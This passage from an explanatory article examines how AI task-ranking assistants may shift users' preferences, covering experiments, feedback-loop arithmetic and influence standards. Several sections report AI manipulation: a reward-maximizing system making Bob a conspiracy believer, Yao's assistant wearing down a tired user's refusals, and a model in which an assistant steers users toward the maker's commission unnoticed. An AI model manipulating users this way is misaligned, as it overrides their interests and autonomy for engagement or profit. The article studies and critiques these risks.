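| Psychologists: you favour life expectancy | not tested | 60% |
| Psychologists: you favour dependents | not tested | 42% |

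The only clear effect was a 20-point rise in the figure when feedback supposedly from psychologists said that people favoured life expectancy. The AI version of this feedback raised the figure by 11 points in the second study (p = 0.056) and by 5 in the third (p = 0.15). Feedback about dependents should have lowered the figure, but the figure was lower in only one of the four groups that received it, and not significantly.

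The first study found almost no effect of the life expectancy feedback, although Chan and colleagues write that all three studies found some effect in the expected direction. The 45% in the third study's AI group is the same as the 45% among people in the second study who got no feedback. The 11-point difference is about 0.3 standard deviations, based on the spread of about 36 points implied by the paper's own breakdown of two groups. The published standard deviations of 10 to 13 points would make the difference very large, but they can't be the spread between individuals.

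The psychologists' greater influence could be due to the word "expert", which the AI feedback lacked. The researchers also told people that their decisions would either train an AI system or help psychologists develop a test, and people may have tried harder to be consistent for the psychologists. The experiment predates today's chat assistants, so people who use one daily might respond differently to an AI system's description of them.

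People's agreement with the feedback is more striking than its effect on their choices. About 73% of those asked in one group agreed that they favoured life expectancy, and about 69% of those asked in the other agreed that they favoured dependents. Because the researchers assigned the feedback at random, roughly four in ten people would probably have agreed with whichever description they received. Psychologists call a similar readiness to accept vague personality descriptions the Barnum effect.

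People who disagreed with the feedback mostly chose against it. Those who rejected the claim that they favoured life expectancy chose the patient who would live longer only 19% of the time. This could be a backlash, but the same pattern would appear if the feedback had no effect and these people knew their own priorities. The studies ended soon after the decisions, so they can't show whether any change lasted.

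### Defending a choice someone did not make

People can also accept false information about a choice they made seconds earlier. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in which people saw pairs of photographs of women and picked the more attractive face. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs, then asked people why they had chosen the face they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons they gave for swapped choices were similar to their reasons for real ones in certainty, emotion and detail. Johansson and Hall called this effect choice blindness.

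Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with replies from AI systems. Each of 50 people compared 20 pairs of replies and picked the better one. Four times, the next page showed the rejected reply as the person's choice and asked for a justification. People failed to report 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 never reported one.

That figure may overstate how often people failed to notice. A participant counted as noticing only if she wrote that the reply was not the one she had picked, but 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness in their justifications or in a later questionnaire. Participants also had little reason to care which reply was better. People might be more likely to object if an assistant got their views of their children or careers wrong.

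Wu did not test whether the swaps changed people's later preferences, but cites earlier experiments in which such swaps did. People falsely told they had chosen a particular face were more likely to choose it later, and false reports of people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. Chan and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which the effect on political attitudes lasted longer when people had explained the position they were falsely told they held. An assistant that asks "Why does urgency matter so much to you?" might therefore have more influence than one that only displays the estimate.

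It may also matter whether people think a choice was their own. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan in which people picked between options they couldn't properly see. Their liking for the option they had supposedly picked later increased, but only if they believed that they, and not a computer, had made the choice. By that reasoning, telling someone "you put urgent tasks first" could influence them more than "we suggest urgent tasks first". The evidence is mixed, however. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* reports a later experiment with 44 people, which found no change in liking after a blind choice.

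AI judges can't simply replace people. Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred the reply they had actually rejected. Nine of them almost never accepted this false claim while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. But when Wu correctly stated a model's choice and then argued for the other reply, the typical model switched about 91% of the time.

### When the system learns from someone it has influenced

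The feedback discussed so far has been fixed. A real assistant can update its estimate of a person's priorities from what the person does next, but the earlier estimate may have influenced that behavior. A recommender system has the same problem when it learns from ratings that people gave after seeing its predictions.

Suppose a person gives urgency a weight of 0.4, and the system estimates it at 0.7. Each round, she sees the estimate and shifts her own weight 20% of the way toward it. The system then learns from her answers and moves its estimate halfway to her new weight.

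| Round | Person's weight | System's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.484 | 0.532 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.494 | 0.513 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.008 |

Her weight on urgency and the system's estimate of it both settle at 0.5. She has moved a third of the way to the system's first guess, but its prediction error has vanished, so a developer who checked only its accuracy would conclude that it had learned her priorities. With the scores from the to-do list, her own ranking changes in the first round, when her weight on urgency passes 5/11. The tax form then moves above the book chapter, and the client reply moves above exercise.

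To find her total movement in general, let g be the initial gap, a the share of the gap she closes each round and b the share of the remainder that the system closes. After one round, the gap is (1 − a)(1 − b) times its previous size. Her movements are therefore ag, then ag(1 − a)(1 − b), and so on, each smaller than the last by the same factor. They add up to

total movement = g × a / (a + b − ab)

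Here that is 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.1. If the system never learns, b is 0 and she eventually moves to 0.7. If it closes 10% of the remaining gap each round, she moves about 71% of the way. A system that corrects itself completely after one round still moves her by 20% of the gap, because she has already seen its first estimate.

It therefore helps if the system learns about her priorities before it shows her an estimate. If it first closes half the gap between its estimate and her priorities, the first estimate she sees is 0.55, and both settle at 0.45. Her priorities then move half as far, and the chapter stays ahead of the tax form.

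The calculation assumes that her shifts never fade. This may well be wrong, since the shift in value priorities after one chatbot conversation had mostly disappeared by the next task. If her weight drifts even slightly back towards 0.4 between rounds, both she and the system eventually end up at 0.4, though this could take a long time. It also isn't obvious that 0.4 is her true weight. She may say that importance matters most while spending every day on urgent tasks, and the system's estimate could then help her notice the mismatch.

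A developer could detect the loop by asking people for their weights before showing them an estimate, and by hiding the estimate from a random group of users. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether the loop exists. When Wu reversed 10% of the human choices used to train a model that scores replies, the model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

### Penalizing shifts in simulated users

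Nobody in this example designed the system to change people's preferences. But a system that learns to maximize engagement over time may get more of it by changing them, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to predict and limit such changes before a company releases a recommender.

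A list of numbers, u, represents a person's preferences at time t, and another list, x, represents an item. Multiplying each number in u by the matching number in x and adding the results gives the item's value to the person. People usually choose items they value highly, and what the recommender shows them can change u. From records of what people saw and chose, a model learns to estimate their preferences and predict how those preferences would develop under a different recommender.

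The researchers compare a predicted change with the preferences people started with and with those they would develop if they saw random items, which the researchers call "natural preference shifts". They then judge a person's choices by her current preferences and by each of these other two sets. If a recommender has changed her a great deal, her choices may suit her current preferences but look poor by the other two. The penalized version of the recommender is designed to do well by all three.

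| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By starting preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty prevented the largest shifts but reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss the researchers call slight. The penalized recommender's good scores are partly expected, since it was trained on these same measures.

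All the users were simulated. The researchers built the simulation so that changing users' preferences would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that real settings may not work this way. Their results show that the method can work if people behave like the simulated users, but they do not show how much real recommenders change real people's preferences. The random comparison would also be awkward for a task list, because even a random order puts some task first.

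### Eight standards for acceptable influence

If a system can change what someone wants, its designers have to decide which of her preferences it should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compared eight answers. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step to earn rewards, in which the reward function is fixed. Their version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action a can change both the state of the world, s, and θ, with probabilities

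P(next s, next θ | current s, current θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function, so a person may score the same action differently before and after the system changes her θ. The researchers call the problem normatively ambiguous when no single way of acting is best under the reward function of every θ she could reach.

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he became a believer. The first one he sees scores −100 by his current preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. If a system adds up his scores as they occur, showing him the theories gives a higher total by the third step, so the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

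Judging everything by a person's initial preferences can also go wrong. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

| Standard | Which preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
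| Final | Those she has at the end | Ignores any objections she had before the system changed her |
| Initial | Those she starts with | Can lock her in, or make her miserable, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time | Those at each moment, provided the system leaves their natural development unchanged | Often permits little except doing nothing |
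| Myopic | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set that someone has judged correct | Someone has to make that judgement |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set she could reach, each of which must rate the system at least as good as inaction | May leave inaction as the only option |

The researchers call the last one ParetoUD. Among the policies that pass its test, it also rules out any that could be improved according to one set of preferences without becoming worse according to another.

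The urgency example shows how much the choice of standard matters. By the final standard, the loop did no harm, because the person ends up with a weight of 0.5 and a list that matches it, but by the initial standard, the system should have kept the chapter first. An assistant that followed something like ParetoUD could safely say only what both weights support. It could put the tax form before the reply and the chapter before exercise, but it couldn't say whether to start with the tax form or the chapter, which is probably what she wanted to know.

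These examples are thought experiments, and the paper includes no data from people. They show that each standard can fail, but not how often. The model also assumes that the designer knows a person's possible preferences and how they change. The researchers argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because choosing a standard remains difficult even with perfect knowledge.

### Limits on how far a system may move someone

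Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence is unavoidable, so designers should limit it. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They say a system should avoid creating conflict between these layers, avoid worsening factual errors, and keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. She should also endorse the result afterwards. This last requirement is not enough by itself, since a system could change her until she approved.

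A further requirement, bounded influence, is meant to prevent that. It compares the person's expected preferences with those she would have had under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. If D(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the system must satisfy

D(0) + D(1) + … + D(T) ≤ B, and D(t) ≤ δ at every step

where B is the total influence allowed and δ is the most allowed at any one time. Suppose the person with the urgency weight would have stayed at 0.4 without the system. Her distance from the baseline is 0.06 after one round and approaches 0.1, so after ten rounds the total is about 0.93. A shift of 0.3 that vanished after a single round would add only 0.3. The total therefore penalizes a small lasting drift more than a large temporary shift, which seems right for a system people use every day.

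The second condition works less well. Kanwal and Tran intend it to limit the speed of change, but it caps the distance from the baseline, so it would allow a sudden jump that stays within the cap. They offer no data to support the proposal, and they leave B, δ, the baseline and the way to measure preferences for later work.

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes a different kind of drift, in which a system relies more and more on its earlier inferences about a user and less on what she says now. In an invented scene, a user tells her assistant that she is too tired to finish a report. The assistant has inferred that she fears losing her job, so it responds to each refusal by suggesting an easier way to write the report, and she eventually gives in. The system has stopped learning from her, and b in the earlier formula is close to 0, which is when the person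 moves furthest. Yao assumes that the system chooses whatever keeps the user talking, but gives no measurements showing that real assistants work this way.

### What long trials have tested

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, call for recording conversations over months and repeatedly measuring people's values, wellbeing and dependence on AI. They warn against relying on language models to estimate these from a person's messages, because such estimates are rough. An assistant that displayed these estimates would show people another uncertain description of themselves.

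Mitchell and colleagues describe five controlled studies of loneliness, companionship, dependence and flattery, which lasted between three and twelve weeks. None tested a system that ranked people's priorities, and no one appears to have published a months-long trial of an AI that does this.

Some evidence suggests that using AI changes what people want from it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who talked to an AI system about personal experiences became more likely to choose AI over a human the next time, regardless of their initial preference. They also came to think more highly of AI's ability to give support, so at least part of the change may be due to learning. If people likewise come to trust an assistant's estimate of their priorities, they could close a larger share of the gap between their priorities and the estimate each round as they keep using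 it.

The closest long experiment with a ranking system concerns social media. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a field experiment that randomly assigned X users to either a chronological or a platform-ranked feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made people's political opinions more conservative, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. People on the ranked feed had started following conservative activists, and kept following them after switching to the chronological one.

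The feed ranked other people's posts, so its effect may have come from what users read rather than the order of the posts. Still, users' choices about which accounts to follow outlasted the influence behind them.

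## Whose preferences a task ranking contains

X chose the order of posts in its ranked feed. A ranking of a person's own tasks can also reflect other people's preferences, even if she wrote every item herself. A ranking's encoded preferences are the preferences it reflects, whoever holds them. They depend on how the software produces the order, which differs greatly between a system that learns from task-app records and a chat assistant that is given only a list.

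### Learning from what people tick off

*Grounded Task Prioritization with Context-Aware Sequential Ranking* (2021) describes a system that ranks a user's pending tasks based on the tasks themselves and the user's past actions in the app. The researchers built it using a large set of anonymized logs from a popular task manager and report that it outperformed several baselines and earlier models for ranking from sequences.

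Rankers of this general type usually learn by replaying the past. The software picks a moment in a user's log, say Tuesday at nine, and finds the tasks that were open. It gives each task i a score z, based on things like the wording of the task and what the user did before. A common formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(task i is next) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

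With only two tasks, this is the Bradley–Terry formula for paired comparisons, with exp(z) as each task's strength. The software then looks up which task the user completed next and adjusts the model so that this task scores higher and the others lower. After many adjustments, the tasks that people are likely to complete soon rank highest.

A model that learns this way is trained to reproduce the order in which people completed their tasks. If someone replies to the client on Monday, files the tax form on Tuesday and never touches the book chapter, a ranking in that order, with the chapter last, counts as perfect.

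But people may complete a task early because it takes five minutes or because a manager is waiting. A book may matter more than anything else on the list yet produce one tick in two years, while errands produce hundreds. Ticks are also a rough record of what people did. In *Task Completion Detection*, White, Hassan Awadallah and Sim (2019) point out that users have to mark tasks complete by hand, so lists often contain tasks they have already finished. The 2021 researchers found that people record completion differently for different kinds of tasks. A model could therefore partly learn when people tidy their lists. If the app already ranked tasks, the model could also learn from choices that ranking had influenced.

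Behaviour is still some evidence of what people value, since most people spend time on things that matter to them. Predicting the next task also helps someone who just wants to find it quickly. But a ranker can become very accurate at predicting the next task without any evidence of what the user would put first if she stopped to think.

### A chat assistant that sees only the list

A chat assistant that ranks four tasks from their names alone has to supply almost everything else, including facts such as when each task is due and how long it will take. It may assume that a tax form is due soon because tax forms often are, and the user can correct it if that is wrong. Its criteria and weights are harder to correct because they are preferences rather than claims about the world. If it puts deadlines ahead of long-term projects, the user may not notice that the assistant has supplied a preference.

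The assistant could ask her instead. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models this choice mathematically. It assumes that each user belongs to a cluster of people with similar preferences, but that each of her preferences has some probability of differing from the cluster's. The best policy is to work out which cluster she belongs to and then guess her remaining preferences from it. The best number of questions depends on how often people differ from their cluster, and can be several or none.

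When the assistant skips a question, it infers the user's answer from a cluster of people who resemble her. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no preferences and people match their cluster on eight of them on average. Guessing from the cluster gets eight right for a typical member, but only four for someone who differs on six. A developer who looked at the average would see a good result and no reason to have the assistant ask more questions.

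Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, object to clarifying questions for a different reason. Such questions assume an expert user who already knows what she wants, which the researchers consider unrealistic. They argue that AI agents should help people construct their preferences instead of only eliciting them. This fits the evidence on constructed preferences, but it gives the assistant more influence over what people come to prefer.

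### Criteria that come with the product

Some task apps publish their criteria. Leantime, which makes project management software, documents an AI feature that starts with up to ten of the tasks due soonest that week. The AI then picks one of three principles to order them. The Pareto principle holds that 20% of the work produces 80% of the results. The "Goldilocks rule" favours tasks of manageable difficulty. "Task pairing" puts one or two small tasks before a large one, to help people get started.

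These principles can conflict. A dull five-minute form might come first under task pairing but late under the Goldilocks rule. Leantime acknowledges that research on pairing is mixed and that people who start small may never reach the big tasks. It chose to start small mainly because of ADHD, since getting started can be the hardest part. That is reasonable for many of its users, but the company applied the choice to all of them. Users can see which principle the AI used and can switch the feature off, but while it is on they can't group or sort that week's tasks any other way.

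The initial filter may matter more than the three principles. A book chapter with no due date might never reach the AI, in which case none of the principles could raise its rank.

Microsoft made a similar choice in its To Do app, where a section for "tasks that seem important" shows urgent tasks, such as those overdue or due today or tomorrow. In the comments on Microsoft's announcement, one user who already planned each day the evening before objected to the app's morning suggestions, writing "No, you are not in my head". The objection would apply to any app whose only information about a task is its due date.

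Todoist, another task app, also used the habits of its other customers. According to MacStories, a site that covers Apple software, its Smart Schedule feature suggested Friday for renting a film if the user usually rented films on Fridays. But the feature judged urgency partly from all users' tasks, which could put "pay bills" ahead of "watch Harry Potter". Most people would agree with that order, but a film student with an essay due might not.

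### Five sources and how to test for them

A ranking can draw on what the user asked for, her past behaviour, and the preferences of other users, the people who trained the model, and the operator (the business that runs the product). An outsider can test for each of these influences by changing one thing and repeating the request.

| Source | How it gets into the ranking | A way to detect it |
|---|---|---|
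| The user's stated criteria | She writes "health comes first" | Change that one criterion and see whether the order changes |
| The user's past behaviour | App logs or a chatbot's memory | Repeat the request with the history switched off |
| Other users | Patterns from many people's records, or guesses based on people like her | In a fresh account, change a detail such as her age but keep her tasks, deadlines and criteria the same |
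| The people who trained the model | Their ratings of answers and the rules they wrote | Send the same request to models from several developers, outside any product |
| The operator | Built-in rules, defaults and hidden instructions | Compare the product with the same model outside it, or add two similar tasks of which only one benefits the operator |

Chat assistants can give different answers to the same request, so one comparison proves little. If the chapter comes first in 6 of 10 runs with one criterion and 4 of 10 with another, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about two thirds of the time. A gap at least as large as 14 of 20 against 6 of 20 would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The tester should also shuffle the tasks between runs, in case the assistant tends to rank whatever she typed first more highly, which would affect the ranking without reflecting anybody's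 preference.

An unchanged order doesn't prove that the assistant ignored a criterion. In the four-task example, no choice of weights could put the client reply above the tax form. A good test uses tasks that would change places if the assistant followed the instruction.

The two influences hardest to tell apart are those of other people in general and those of the people who trained the model. A language model learns first from an enormous amount of text and then from training that rewards some answers over others. Comparing models from different developers can reveal a leaning peculiar to one company, but not one that all the models share. To find a shared leaning, researchers would need to give a varied group of people the same tasks, facts and instructions and compare their rankings with the models'.

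### Stated wishes and what people reward

An assistant that faithfully follows a person's stated criteria may still not produce the order she likes best. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a public dataset of people rating AI responses to study the gap between what people say they want and what they reward. The 1,396 participants first said how important various qualities were to them, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then rated a total of 29,347 responses on a scale from 1 to 100, comparing up to four models on the same prompt.

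Length was the feature most strongly linked to ratings, although the survey had never mentioned it. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after controlling for other features and the model that wrote it. Relevance to the prompt was worth 3.7 points, while cautious language made almost no difference.

Whether stated priorities matched ratings depended on how the researchers measured each quality. When they used simple text features, such as the number of caution phrases for safety, people who gave a quality higher priority did not, on average, reward the matching feature detectably more. When they instead used other participants' opinions of how well each model performed on a quality, people gave somewhat higher ratings to models that others considered strong on the qualities they prioritized. The stated priorities therefore had some meaning, but they were little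 help in predicting which text features a person would reward.

People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Their general priorities did not predict this. By analogy, a specific request such as "no calls before noon" may be more useful to a ranking system than "I value focus", although nobody in this study ranked tasks.

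Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which of two responses a person would rate higher. A model given no information about the rater got 65.8% of pairs right. Adding personal information raised accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, and using people's stated priorities gave no detectable improvement. A better model of people in general raised accuracy by 1.11 points. When a system has only a short history of a user, nearly all its accuracy may therefore come from other people's preferences, even if its maker describes it as personalized.

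People seemed to differ consistently in how much they rewarded length, so the reason was not that everyone wanted the same thing. But the median person had only six conversations, and estimates from one half of a person's conversations barely correlated with estimates from the other half. People probably differ more in their life priorities than in their taste for chatbot answers, which would make personal information more useful to a task ranker. The models also dated from late 2023. And people may not care on reflection about what they reward, since a long answer can just look more thorough.

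### Ranking from a described taste

A model may do better if people can describe their tastes in their own words. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) asked 781 workers on Prolific, a site for paid online studies, to explain what kinds of study they liked, as if guiding a friend who would choose for them. The workers then ranked 50 studies that differed in pay, length and content. The list started in random order, and they could move items as much as they wished.

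A language model used each description to give the studies values between 0 and 1. The worker's own first choice got 1, and the study that seemed to fit the description worst got 0. For every other study, the model estimated the probability p at which the worker would be indifferent between getting that study for certain and taking a gamble with a chance p of getting the first choice and a chance 1 − p of getting the worst fit. That p became the study's value. For example, a study scored 0.7 if the model estimated that the worker would give it up only for a gamble with at least a 70% chance of the first choice.

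The rankings from these values were much closer to the workers' own than random orders would have been. They tended to be closer for workers who had moved more items (r = −0.38 between moves and distance). Rusak and colleagues conclude that the comparison probably understates the model's accuracy, because the rankings of workers who put in little effort were a poor benchmark. Careful workers may also have written better descriptions, which would produce the same correlation.

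Most workers sorted their favourites in their own lists and left much of the middle alone. Their final lists were only about 19 moves from where they had started, whereas turning one random order of 50 items into another takes about 39 moves on average. MBA students ranking 31 possible course projects also left their lists partly unsorted, even though they had days to do it and knew that their rankings would decide what they worked on.

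A ranking that a person submits herself can contain much of the software's starting order. If an app treats it as a full record of her preferences, it will learn from pairs of tasks she never compared.

The researchers ran a follow-up because the lists were an unreliable benchmark. Two days later, 704 workers chose between studies that three simulated methods had assigned to them. One method used the workers' own rankings, one used the model's values, and one let each worker apply for a single study and risk losing it to someone else. When many workers wanted the same studies, they tended to prefer the results of the first two methods to the result of applying. This suggests that the model's values were useful, but not that they were better than the workers' own rankings, because the methods also differed in how they shared out the studies. Applying sometimes produced no assignment, which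 left workers with fewer options to choose from.

Descriptions have an advantage over lists because they can cover tasks nobody has seen yet. One worker wanted to avoid anything about animals after an upsetting study, and another had no webcam. A model can apply such limits to every new task. But the first worker also wrote that they liked most tasks and were "not too picky". Where a description gives no guidance, the model still has to assign a value, and the difference between a 0.5 and a 0.6 comes from the model's training.

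### Steering through the order of questions

An assistant that asks questions before it ranks anything can also influence the result through its choice of questions. Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026), economists who did much of the work at Google Research, analysed this with a mathematical model in *Controlling the Conversation*. In their model, a user doesn't know the options, and each question divides them into groups. She can tell how good each group is on average and picks the best one, and the questions continue until she has picked a single item. The assistant has its own ranking of the items, which could reflect anything from fairness to profit.

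Suppose that four restaurants are worth 10, 6, 3 and 1 to a diner, and that the assistant's maker earns a commission from the one worth 6. The assistant asks about that one, "Would you like this one, or something else?" The other three average 4.67, so she accepts. If it had asked the same question about the best restaurant, she would have taken that one, since the rest average 3.33. The assistant can only steer her to restaurants worth at least the overall average of 5, so no sequence of questions could lead her to the ones worth 3 or 1.

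The diner also never regrets an answer, because she picked the better one each time and nothing she learns later makes the one she rejected look better. She could leave the conversation satisfied without learning that the list included a restaurant worth 10.

The assistant in this model is limited mainly by not knowing the user's values. If it always recommends items in the same order, its maker can end up with almost nothing in the worst case. If it instead picks the order at random with suitable probabilities, it can guarantee its maker, on average, at least 1/(n − 1) of what the maker would get if the assistant knew those values fully, where n is the number of items. With four restaurants, that is a third. An assistant with a long memory of someone is closer to full knowledge, so it could steer that person more effectively than an assistant that has just met them.

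In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio argues that requiring complete transparency has a drawback, because a fully predictable algorithm is fragile. But in the model, this fragility lowers the platform's payoff. Users share the loss only if the platform shares their preferences, and otherwise the fragility protects them. Randomness would also make steering harder to detect, since a tester would need many conversations to find a pattern.

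Banchio and colleagues present the model as a theoretical exercise, with no data behind it. It also fits shopping better than to-do lists, because a person who wrote her own tasks knows far more about each one than an average could tell her. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) offers some evidence from shopping. It tested a chatbot's influence on people choosing between two products and reports that the chatbot could steer their choices without being detected.

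### The values of models and the promises of developers

Researchers have begun to audit the values that language models express, which is the most direct evidence of how the people who train them influence them. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic researchers analysed about 300,000 conversations in which the company's model, Claude, had to make a judgement. The most common values were practical, such as helpfulness, professionalism and clarity. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28% of the conversations and resisted them in 3%. A model that often agrees with users can still have leanings of its own, since someone who pastes in a bare list has expressed no values for it to support.

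*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave twelve models more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. The models' answers diverged substantially in over 70,000 cases, and models from the same developer tended to favour the same values. Someone who switches assistants might therefore get a different order for the same tasks. The audits that Rahman and colleagues cite found that models share a leaning towards personal focus, which comparing assistants would not reveal.

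The developers have also published documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to steer users towards the models' own agenda, and counts selective emphasis as a form of steering. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to consider the goals behind a request, not just its literal wording, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. It says reliance on Claude is acceptable only where the person would endorse it on reflection.

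Both companies let operators customize the model within limits, so a task app could put deadlines first under either document. It is also unclear how a rule against selective emphasis would apply to a ranking, which exists to emphasize some items over others. At a minimum, an assistant could name the criterion it used and show how the order would change under another. Both documents describe intended behavior, and only tests can show how closely the models follow them.

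### Considered aims and daily habits

A ranking that departs from a person's habits may serve her better than one that follows them. If someone means to write a book but spends every morning on email, a system that learned from her behaviour would put email at the top of her list. An assistant that put writing first would be closer to what she says she wants.

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) models an assistant that shows a person a few options, from which she picks one but sometimes makes mistakes. It proves that the assistant can leave her better off if its ranking differs from hers on the items she values least.

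An assistant's ranking mistake can improve a person's choices by making the worse option easier to reject. Suppose, as an invented example, that a person sees two tasks at a time and picks each with probability proportional to its worth to her, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Offered tasks worth 6 and 2, she picks the better one 75% of the time and gets 5.0 on average. If the assistant wrongly ranks a task worth 1 above the one worth 2, and so offers her the tasks worth 6 and 1, she picks the better one 86% of the time and gets about 5.3. The benefit disappears when the assistant demotes a task she values highly. If it replaces the task worth 6 with the one worth 1, she has to choose between 2 and 1, and her average falls to about 1.7.

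An assistant can therefore safely disagree with someone only about things that don't matter much to her, so it has to know what does. Her habits and her stated aims may conflict, and neither is always right. She may be avoiding the chapter because it is difficult, in which case a push would help. Or she may have lost interest in the book without admitting it yet, in which case the months she has spent on email are better evidence of what she wants than her stated aim.

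*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a benchmark for a similar problem with political opinions. It tells beneficial AI influence from harmful influence by comparison with deliberative polling, in which people receive balanced information, discuss an issue with others and then give their views. Nobody can convene a balanced panel on one person's to-do list, but that person could do something similar by talking her priorities over with people who know her, away from the assistant. She could then check whether the assistant's rankings move her towards the conclusions she reached in those conversations or away from them.

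The case for overriding habit is strongest when the person has set a specific rule herself, such as "an hour on the chapter before I open my email". She can easily tell whether the assistant is following it, and she can cancel it if she changes her mind about the book. An aim that the assistant infers from her behaviour deserves much less trust, since six conversations were too few to tell how much someone cares about the length of an answer.
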